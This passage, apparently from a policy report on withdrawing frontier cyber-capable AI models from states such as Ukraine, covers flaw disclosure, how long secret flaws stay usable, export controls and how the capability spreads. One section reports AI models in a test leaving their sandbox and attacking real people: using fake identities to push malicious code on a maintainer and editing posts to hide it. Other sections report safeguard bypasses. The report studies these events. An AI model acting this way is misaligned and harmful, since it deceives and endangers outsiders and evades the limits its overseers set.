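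Mythos may also be less special than this suggests. According to the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government in June to say that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. They were arguing against restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to play the models down, but they also had experience with the alternatives.

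### When the model attacks outsiders

So far the person using the model has chosen between repair and attack, but in July 2026 a model made that choice. AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. In each run the model had a challenge, such as retrieving protected data from the simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which models went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

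AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, a later model to which Anthropic also limited access, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the files. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

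None of the serious attempts worked, and AISI found no resulting harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it in a secure environment. AISI thinks the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a setup mistake led the model to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, but other runs went wrong even when the model had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misbehavior in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That is a shaky estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because agents picked up where others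 had left off, so the runs weren't independent.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious excuse for the model, that it thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to it, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

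Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 added facts, it went on attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also used bad arguments to reach convenient conclusions. For example, it decided that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

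The experiment has limits. A line in a summary carries less authority than an instruction from the user, so a clear order at the start might have worked better. The result also depends partly on wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven models showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did. When the question was about harm, six did. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. In September AISI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

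AISI's test was not the only time this happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. This suggests such events are rare, although most of those records did not involve hacking.

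When Cloudflare's traffic filter makes a mistake, it only turns away some of the ministry's own visitors. An AI agent that the ministry deploys on its own network could end up attacking a hospital's supplier in a third country, and the victim would trace the attack back to the ministry. That could be very damaging for a state at war, since few people would believe that the software had acted without instructions.

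AISI says there is no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing. Still, early access brings users somewhat closer to AISI's test conditions, because Anthropic offers approved security teams its most capable models with weaker blocking filters. AISI noticed the problem only when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. A ministry with fewer specialists could easily take longer to notice.

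### The defenders' head start

Defenders can reply that they still gain more from these models than attackers do. They know their own systems and can look for flaws first, by scanning code before they release it. Above all, a single patch can fix a flaw for everyone who runs the program, while an attacker who finds the flaw has to break into each victim separately. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect every Firefox user who installs the update, including those in Ukraine.

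This is a strong argument, and the timing works for a single flaw. Suppose it takes two weeks to check and report a flaw, two weeks to patch it, and six weeks for the patch to reach most machines, or ten weeks in total. The patching time is Anthropic's average for serious flaws. The other two figures are assumptions, though six weeks fits with Just Security's remark that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install patches. In June Anthropic expected other companies to catch up in 6 to 12 months, so this flaw would be gone from most machines before they did.

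The backlog of unreported flaws undermines this calculation. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws after scanning for what it called a few months. If that means three, reporting all of the nearly 3,900 it expected to confirm would take about 22 months from the start of the scan at the same pace. The last reports would go out around the end of 2027, more than six months after the latest date in Anthropic's forecast, and maintainers would still have to write the patches. The two-week average probably also understates how long patching takes, because it can only include flaws that already have a patch.

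The pace may well have picked up since. Anthropic has funded open-source security groups and arranged for maintainers to get help sorting reports, and many Glasswing partners now use the model to write patches as well as find flaws, as Anthropic noted in June. But giving senders a better model can't do much to speed up maintainers who ask for fewer reports, because someone has to review each patch before it goes into software that a power station might run.

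Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated. Just Security expects the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use to shrink to minutes or hours. It also notes that many schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems for which no patch exists. In a country at war, an administrator may have to choose between installing an update and keeping a service running through a power cut.

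The head start is therefore most reliable where the same organisation finds the flaw, writes the patch and installs it. A ministry can do all three for its own websites and registers, which no software company is likely to scan. For widely used software such as Windows or Linux, a state's early access improves everyone's safety only if the state reports the flaws it finds. A state that keeps a flaw secret can exploit it for longer when patching is slow.

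## What ends and what remains when access is withdrawn

Once a state has learned of a flaw from an AI model, the model's developer can't take that knowledge back. The developer can only end the state's access so that it learns of no more flaws this way, and even that depends on whose computers run the model.

### Three forms of delivery

A state that worries about losing hosted access might ask instead for a copy of the model that runs inside its own secured network, or for the model weights. The table's entries for these two forms follow from who controls the computers, and a contract could change some details.

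| Form of delivery | Who can switch it off | How fast | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer, its cloud partner, or a government that can give them orders | Within hours | Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and know-how |
| A copy inside the state's secured network | The state, and also the developer if the copy needs a licence that expires | Hours to months, or never if the copy needs no licence | The same, plus a working model until the licence expires or someone deletes the copy |
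| Transfer of model weights | Only the state | The developer can't | The same, plus the model itself for good |

Most wartime protective services resembled hosted access, since providers such as Cloudflare and SpaceX could switch them off from abroad. Microsoft's Defender was closer to a copy inside the state's network because it ran on Ukrainian machines, though it relied on Microsoft for updates. Without them, it would have kept blocking the malware it could already detect but missed much of the new malware.

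The outcome is hardest to determine for a copy of the model inside a secured network. The developer could make the model stop unless it receives a new licence every week, much as Cloudflare's local servers in Ukraine became useless if they lost their connection. But then a missile that cut the ministry's line for eight days would also switch off the model. A state at war would want a copy that keeps working through a long outage, and it could also keep using that copy during a long dispute with the developer.

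A developer that has given a state its model's weights can still refuse to supply the next model. That is a real loss for the state when models improve quickly, as when Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in two months. But the old model works as well as it did before, and the state can use it on any program it chooses.

### When filtering stops and when discovery stops

If Cloudflare stopped serving a Ukrainian ministry, the ministry's public DNS record would still send visitors to Cloudflare's machines, so its website would probably be down until someone changed the record. After that, traffic would go straight to the ministry's own internet connection, and the next large flood of attack traffic would fill it, no matter how many attacks Cloudflare had blocked before.

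Suppose instead that the ministry loses access to an AI model. With the model's help, it has found 40 flaws in its land registry and patched 30. Those patches keep working. The ministry still has its notes on the other ten flaws, and its programmers can fix them without the model. But it can no longer use the model to look for flaws not yet found, including any in code the ministry writes next month, so its protection weakens slowly as the registry changes.

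Some of the patches may be incomplete. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI and public vulnerability records, cites earlier work in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. At that rate, about two of the ministry's 30 patches would need redoing.

For software that other people maintain, much of the protection may arrive after access has ended. Lbath and colleagues count 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to outside maintainers by November 2026. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that a security firm reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic reported directly, or about 12% overall. A state that reported everything it found and then lost access would leave a similar backlog of unfixed flaws, which maintainers could keep working through without the model.

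A software flaw that a state has found and kept secret also remains after access is withdrawn. It endangers everyone who runs the software until the maker learns of it and releases a patch. The AI developer could sometimes tell the maker, because a hosted model's answers pass through servers the developer controls. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer with such records could in principle look up what a state's staff had found in the past month and report it to the software's makers. It would miss anything older, though, and few governments would sign up with a supplier that might report their findings.

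The threat of withdrawing AI access therefore weakens as a state accumulates findings, whereas a company that filters a ministry's traffic can threaten withdrawal as effectively on the hundredth day as on the first. Most Glasswing partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in about a month, so a state that meant to keep its findings secret might have most of what it wanted before the developer noticed anything wrong.

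### How long kept flaws stay usable

Kept flaws don't last forever, because other people find them or a software update happens to remove them. Suppose that a state has K kept flaws when its access ends, and that each has the same chance of dying in any given week, however old it is. If their mean life is L years, the number still usable after t years is about

K·e^(−t/L)

The best-known estimate of L comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND. The study uses data on 207 zero-days for which a private group had developed exploits between 2002 and 2016. Many of these were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used a method that life insurers use to estimate lifespans while most of their customers are still alive. The mean lifespan was 6.9 years. In a talk on the study, Ablon (2017) explained that this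 figure is the area under an exponential curve, so it can be used in the formula without adjustment.

With K = 100, t = 1 year and a mean life L of 6.9 years, the formula gives 100·e^(−0.145), or about 87 flaws. With a mean life of half a year, it gives 100·e^(−2), or about 14.

The curve fits RAND's data well for long-lived flaws but less well for short-lived ones. It implies that a quarter of flaws die within two years, but in the data a quarter died within about 18 months. At that faster rate, about 83 of the 100 would survive the first year.

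Other estimates from before the AI boom are shorter. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the zero-day supplier Exodus, who put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. Another RAND report gives 1,115 days, about three years, for flaws in companies' IT infrastructure.

AI scanning may shorten L because many more people now search the same code. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the main public list of vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among entries that name a finder, the number of different finders was 2.6 times that of a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups never credited before. Serious flaws at least ten years old, which a spy agency might have been keeping secret, turned up 6 to 11 times as often from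 July to October as in 2025.

If the rate at which kept flaws die has risen as much as the rate at which people report flaws, RAND's 6.9 years can simply be divided by the increase:

| Assumption | Mean life L | Usable after 1 year | Usable after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change since RAND's study | 6.9 years | 87 | 65 |
| Deaths up 2.3 times, like all reported flaws | 3.0 years | 72 | 37 |
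| Deaths up 6 times, like old, serious flaws (low figure) | 1.15 years | 42 | 7 |
| Deaths up 11 times, like old, serious flaws (high figure) | 0.63 years | 20 | 1 |
| Half a year, chosen for illustration | 0.5 years | 14 | 0 |

These numbers are rough. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of the faulty code is known for only 2 to 3% of entries, and few entries record whether anyone used AI. A reported flaw also stays usable until somebody fixes it, and fixing hasn't sped up. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to software makers, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For L to be half a year, other people would have to find the average kept flaw within roughly two or three months of the state's finding it, which seems too fast for most software.

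A test by the security company Echo looks like evidence that L has hardly changed. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed false reports, 121 possible flaws remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. On this evidence, a state that keeps a flaw its model found might expect other people's models to miss it.

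But the same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Together the models made 143 finds (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), and 43 of them were flaws that at least one other model also found. So if a state had kept a flaw on one model's list secret, there would have been about a 30% chance that a single search with the other two models would find it. RAND found that outsiders had discovered and published only about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year. Three projects are a small sample, and not all software gets scanned with several models, but for popular open-source code, Echo's result suggests that flaws stay secret for less time than RAND's result does.

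Loose talk may further shorten the time a flaw stays secret. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch came out, working from only a rough idea of what it was about. A state that hints at a secret flaw to an ally may now be giving away most of what the ally needs to find it. The same method also helps a state that has lost access, because a weaker model may be able to finish a lead that a stronger one began.

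For flaws in widely used software, a mean life of one to three years seems a better guess than 6.9 years or six months. Withdrawal is more effective when flaws have shorter lives, because a state then needs a steady supply of new ones. If a state has 100 flaws when it is cut off, after three years it will have 65 left if their mean life is 6.9 years, and seven if it is 1.15 years, although a single flaw in the right program may be all it needs.

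It also makes secrecy less attractive. Ablon reasoned that a government is safer disclosing flaws its rivals probably know too, but that disclosing flaws they probably don't know gives up a weapon for little protection.

The formula leaves out flaws that will never be patched. RAND calls a flaw immortal if it is in a product that nobody maintains any more. About one in six of the flaws that were still secret were immortal, and roughly half of all the flaws were still secret, so about 8 in every 100 were both secret and immortal. With a mean life of half a year, the formula leaves none of the 100 flaws after three years, but those eight would still work wherever people ran the old product.

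A flaw can still be useful to an attacker after it is patched, as EternalBlue was three months after its patch. A patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large companies. The formula also treats each flaw separately, although a software maker that rewrites one component may remove a dozen flaws at once.

L also does not measure how dangerous a stockpile is while it lasts. Clary (2017) pointed out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that RAND counted flaws that became public, while critics of secrecy worry more about a rival finding the same flaw and keeping it secret too. Nobody can count those cases from outside. RAND's figures also don't cover theft, which is how the Shadow Brokers came to publish EternalBlue. A state that loses AI access still has to guard the flaws it found, and a state at war with Russia would have to guard them against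 some of the world's most capable hackers.

### The June 2026 order

So far the developer has been the one deciding whether to withdraw access. In June 2026 the US government decided.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon alerted senior White House officials on 12 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

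At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered even those inside the United States, because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access there as an export. It also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

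The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

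Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's side through an unnamed senior official, who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said its unwillingness to address them had damaged trust. The two accounts could both be right, since Anthropic may have been correct that the flaw was small and still have handled a worried government badly. The evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question, although most of it comes from the company itself. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

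Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, which DW describes as a small group of cybersecurity firms. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when its wider group of Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have Mythos 5.

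According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. It also promised government testers expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

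The remedy didn't match the order, because the directive was about foreigners and the filter works the same way for users in the United States and Ukraine. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The government may have had other, unpublished concerns, but a foreign ministry would have learned very little from the settlement about how to avoid being cut off again.

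The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Switching to another American developer would offer only limited protection. The European Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it hoped for access to Mythos, but OpenAI had just released its newer GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

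For defenders, the 18 days were more a nuisance than a disaster. The Glasswing partners initially found an average of about 200 serious flaws each per month. At that pace, 18 days without a model would delay the discovery of about 120 flaws per partner. The actual number was probably smaller, because the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, the model they had been using since April. The flaws they had already patched stayed patched. By contrast, a Ukrainian ministry that went 18 days without traffic filtering would have been open to every DDoS attack in that time.

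The order did not apply to the findings themselves. If a foreign partner was keeping a flaw secret on 11 June, it still knew about it on 13 June.

### The satellite images of March 2025

Ukraine had already lost access to a service without its supplier choosing to withdraw it. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs a portal that gives American officials and more than 55 partner countries access to commercial satellite images bought by the US government. The American satellite company Maxar hosts the portal. Ukraine relied on such images to track Russian troops and assess damage.

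In early March 2025, President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News that Ukrainian forces lost access to the portal's images on 6 March, and the NGA confirmed that it had suspended their access to comply with the administration's directive. The Kyiv Independent reported that access was back on 12 March, the day after American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Ukraine had not broken the portal's terms, and Maxar had no dispute with the Ukrainian government.

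Accounts differ on how far the ban went. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) says that the State Department barred American companies from supplying Ukraine with any satellite data. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) cites industry sources who said that the government had not stopped them photographing Ukraine, and reports that Kyiv could still buy images directly from the companies. The narrower version is more likely, because the NGA and Maxar both mentioned only the portal in their on-the-record statements, and Maxar said that its other customer programmes had not changed.

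On that version, the US government withdrew something it had paid for. Ukraine could get around the suspension by buying the service itself, if it had the money and a willing seller. In June 2026 the government stopped a company from supplying its own product, so no foreign customer could have regained access to Mythos 5 by paying for it.

Ukraine kept the images it had already downloaded, as a state would keep an AI model's findings, but the images went out of date much faster than such findings would. A picture of a bridge may be useful for months, while a picture of a tank column is out of date by evening. Six days without new images could therefore leave an army without current information in some areas, but a state that had kept a stock of software flaws could lose access to the model for six days with little effect.

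### Who is safer after a withdrawal

Russian soldiers gained the most from the imagery suspension, because Ukraine had been using the pictures to watch them. Ending DDoS filtering would likewise help the attackers, and it would expose the ministry and everyone who uses its website. A supplier might still have good reasons to stop, such as a lack of money, but it could hardly claim to be protecting anyone outside the company.

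Ending AI access can protect outsiders. If a ministry has been using a model to break into hospitals abroad, cutting the ministry off makes the next hospital safer, unless it has already found what it needs. Starlink is the closest wartime parallel, since SpaceX's limits on coverage also shielded the targets of Ukrainian attacks. But a saved exploit still works after AI access ends, whereas a drone can't complete its mission once it loses its link.

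A developer that wants to protect outsiders therefore has to act early, ideally by requiring recipients to report flaws as they find them. It also can't guarantee a state that access will continue. Even if Anthropic promised Ukraine never to cut it off without cause, an order like the one on 12 June would still end access the same day.

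## How AI cyber capability spreads beyond its chosen recipients

Anthropic can deny or cut off a state's access to its models, but the state may then get a similar capability from someone else. Cloudflare hardly has this problem, because its traffic filter is very hard to copy and a hostile actor would do little harm with a good copy.

### Why a filtering network is hard to copy

Someone who stole all of Cloudflare's software still couldn't absorb a flood of traffic, because most of a filter's strength comes from data centres in hundreds of cities and fast connections to the telecom companies that carry the world's traffic. If a state had set up its own filter in one building with a 100 Gbps connection, the largest attack that NETSCOUT saw on Ukraine in February 2022, at 132 Gbps, would have filled that connection.

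A filter also gets better as its provider sees more traffic. If hijacked routers attack a shop in Brazil in the morning, the provider protecting the shop can recognise them when they attack a ministry in Kyiv that afternoon. A new provider with ten customers would probably not have seen those routers before.

Cloudflare's customers get little more than a settings page, which doesn't help them build a rival network. Even if Russia built an equally good filter, it would protect Russian websites from being flooded with traffic without making Ukrainian ones easier to attack. Cloudflare could therefore protect any number of ministries and leave its earlier customers no less safe.

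An AI model, by contrast, is a file. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a single AI server. One of the suitcase-sized storage units that Amazon sent to Ukraine could hold 250 copies of the model.

### Four routes

A model's cyber ability can reach people its developer didn't choose in four ways:

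| Route | What spreads | Main cost | Does a larger circle of recipients make it likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or stolen access | Use of the model, until the developer ends it | A login or a helpful insider | Yes, because more people have logins |
| Distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs) | Some of the model's abilities, for good | Very many requests, then training | Somewhat, though general release matters far more |
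| Theft of weights | The whole model, for good | Breaking into a well-guarded company | Only if the developer keeps copies in more places |
| Independent development | Nothing is copied: a rival builds the ability itself | Researchers, chips and data | Hardly |

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly ever since. The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models.

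One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model was a contractor for Anthropic and had login details, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group also needed the model's web address. The Next Web reports that they apparently guessed it from the way Anthropic had named addresses for other models. Data leaked from Mercor, an AI training company, helped them guess.

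The group used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they did not use it for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

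The account of what the group did comes largely from one unnamed person, although the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration to show that it had access. If that account is accurate, Anthropic was lucky that the group wasn't hostile. At the speed the Glasswing partners were finding flaws, a hostile group could have found some worth keeping in two weeks.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He thought that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. If each organisation had 40 users, and each user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 18% with the original 50 organisations and about 55% with the 200 that Glasswing had after June.

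But the April leak came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and a shorter list of recipients wouldn't have prevented it. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had Mythos before CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian government networks. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, which is a guess, but a reasonable one for a defender to plan around.

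### Distillation

A company can distil a model without seeing its weights by sending it many requests and training its own model to produce similar answers. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that developers six to nine months behind the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek, reportedly owe part of their success to this method, and that it requires more or less unrestricted access to the model being copied.

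AISI, the British institute whose tests went wrong in July, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A copier who wanted records of 10,000 such attempts (an assumed number) would pay $850,000, plus the cost of training. The attempts would also use a trillion tokens, more than NATO's communications agency would use in three months at its highest reported rate. A very large recipient might hide that much use, but a small ministry couldn't.

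In 2026 Anthropic and the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House argued that the resulting models fall short of the originals but let foreign companies sell much cheaper products that look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing the cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

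Z.ai came under suspicion again in June over its next model, GLM-5.2. According to TheNote's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, researchers suggested that the company might have illegally distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would explain its rapid progress.

Z.ai's own training may explain at least some of its progress. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3, released in August, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. This doesn't answer the charge about GLM-5.2, and a company can use both methods. Still, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that only copied would struggle to overtake the models it copied from. However, Z.ai reported these scores itself, and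 safeguards may have lowered the American models' scores.

It is therefore unclear how much distillation contributed. GLM-5.2 is suspected of being distilled from models that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling to the general public, so keeping Ukraine out of a restricted programme would not have prevented that. A restricted programme does add one risk, because approved users get answers to cyber requests that the public versions block, and those answers would be especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

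### Theft of weights

Under hosted access, an extra recipient adds little to the risk that the model's weights will be stolen, because the weights stay in place. The risk grows if a developer installs a copy inside a state's network or runs the model in more countries. Leicht warns that many countries outside the United States haven't started thinking about how to secure their data centres.

There is little public evidence on whether outsiders could steal a model's weights from its developer. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said they hadn't reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it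 shut down the access the same day. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The incident shows that outsiders can get into the company's systems quickly, but nobody tested whether they could have stolen the weights, which Anthropic presumably guards more closely than the data the researchers reached.

### Rivals' own models

A rival can build its own model without help from anyone with early access. OpenAI did this almost immediately. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

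Both companies kept their model weights private. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights after two more weeks of safety work, during which only selected security partners could use the model. Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once they had the weights.

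Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested those safeguards for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in a form that malicious actors could use, although defenders could benefit too.

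According to Fasano and colleagues, one company reached the forecast capability less than three months after Anthropic predicted in June that this would take 6 to 12 months. A single company can make the capability widely available by publishing its model's weights. When Ukraine was offered access in September, attackers could already download GLM-5.3, so the offer could give Ukraine a lead only in capabilities that newer models had beyond those of GLM-5.3.

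### How far behind open-weight models are

Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, which is a reason to compare their view with outside measurements. Testers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding the older closed model it matches and counting the months between the two releases.

| Tester | Date of measurement | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
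|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025, internal tests | Those released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | After GLM-5.3's release in August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives the latest figure. Barry used different tests from AISI, so the two 2026 figures don't prove that the gap widened over the summer. AISI's range also combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI regards that as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. AISI hadn't tuned its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

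If Barry counts from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Other results also suggest that Fasano and colleagues' comparison is a little generous to GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but behind the leading models. Mythos Preview's lead therefore probably lasted between about five months, if GLM-5.3 was its equal, and seven, if Barry's gap also applies to Mythos.

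Another Chinese company is catching up alongside Z.ai. On 23 July, the British and American testing bodies reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Meanwhile, closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that, with safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Each new closed model gives its early users a new lead, so developers have to choose the recipients again with every release.

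### Fast and wide, or slow and small

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but people draw opposite conclusions from how short it is. Some want developers to give defenders access quickly and widely, because attackers will soon have the same ability whatever the developer does. OpenAI has moved in this direction, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* connects the company's September expansion to fears that open-weight models will bring AI-enabled attacks sooner than expected.

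Z.ai goes furthest, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Hugging Face's experience supports that argument. The company, which hosts AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American models hindered its work. But publishing weights gives attackers the model on the same day as most defenders. Z.ai's partners had a two-week head start, while fixing a single flaw on most machines might take ten weeks.

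Others think a short lead is a reason to give few recipients access. If defenders have only six months, a leak that shortens that time by two months is a serious loss. Leicht wants wide access but points out that computing power is scarce, so a developer that serves one more state has less for everyone else. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* argues that a state with offensive cyber capabilities gains from exclusivity, because sharing the model would help its rivals fix their flaws. That might explain why the United States would refuse China access, but it is not a reason to refuse Ukraine.

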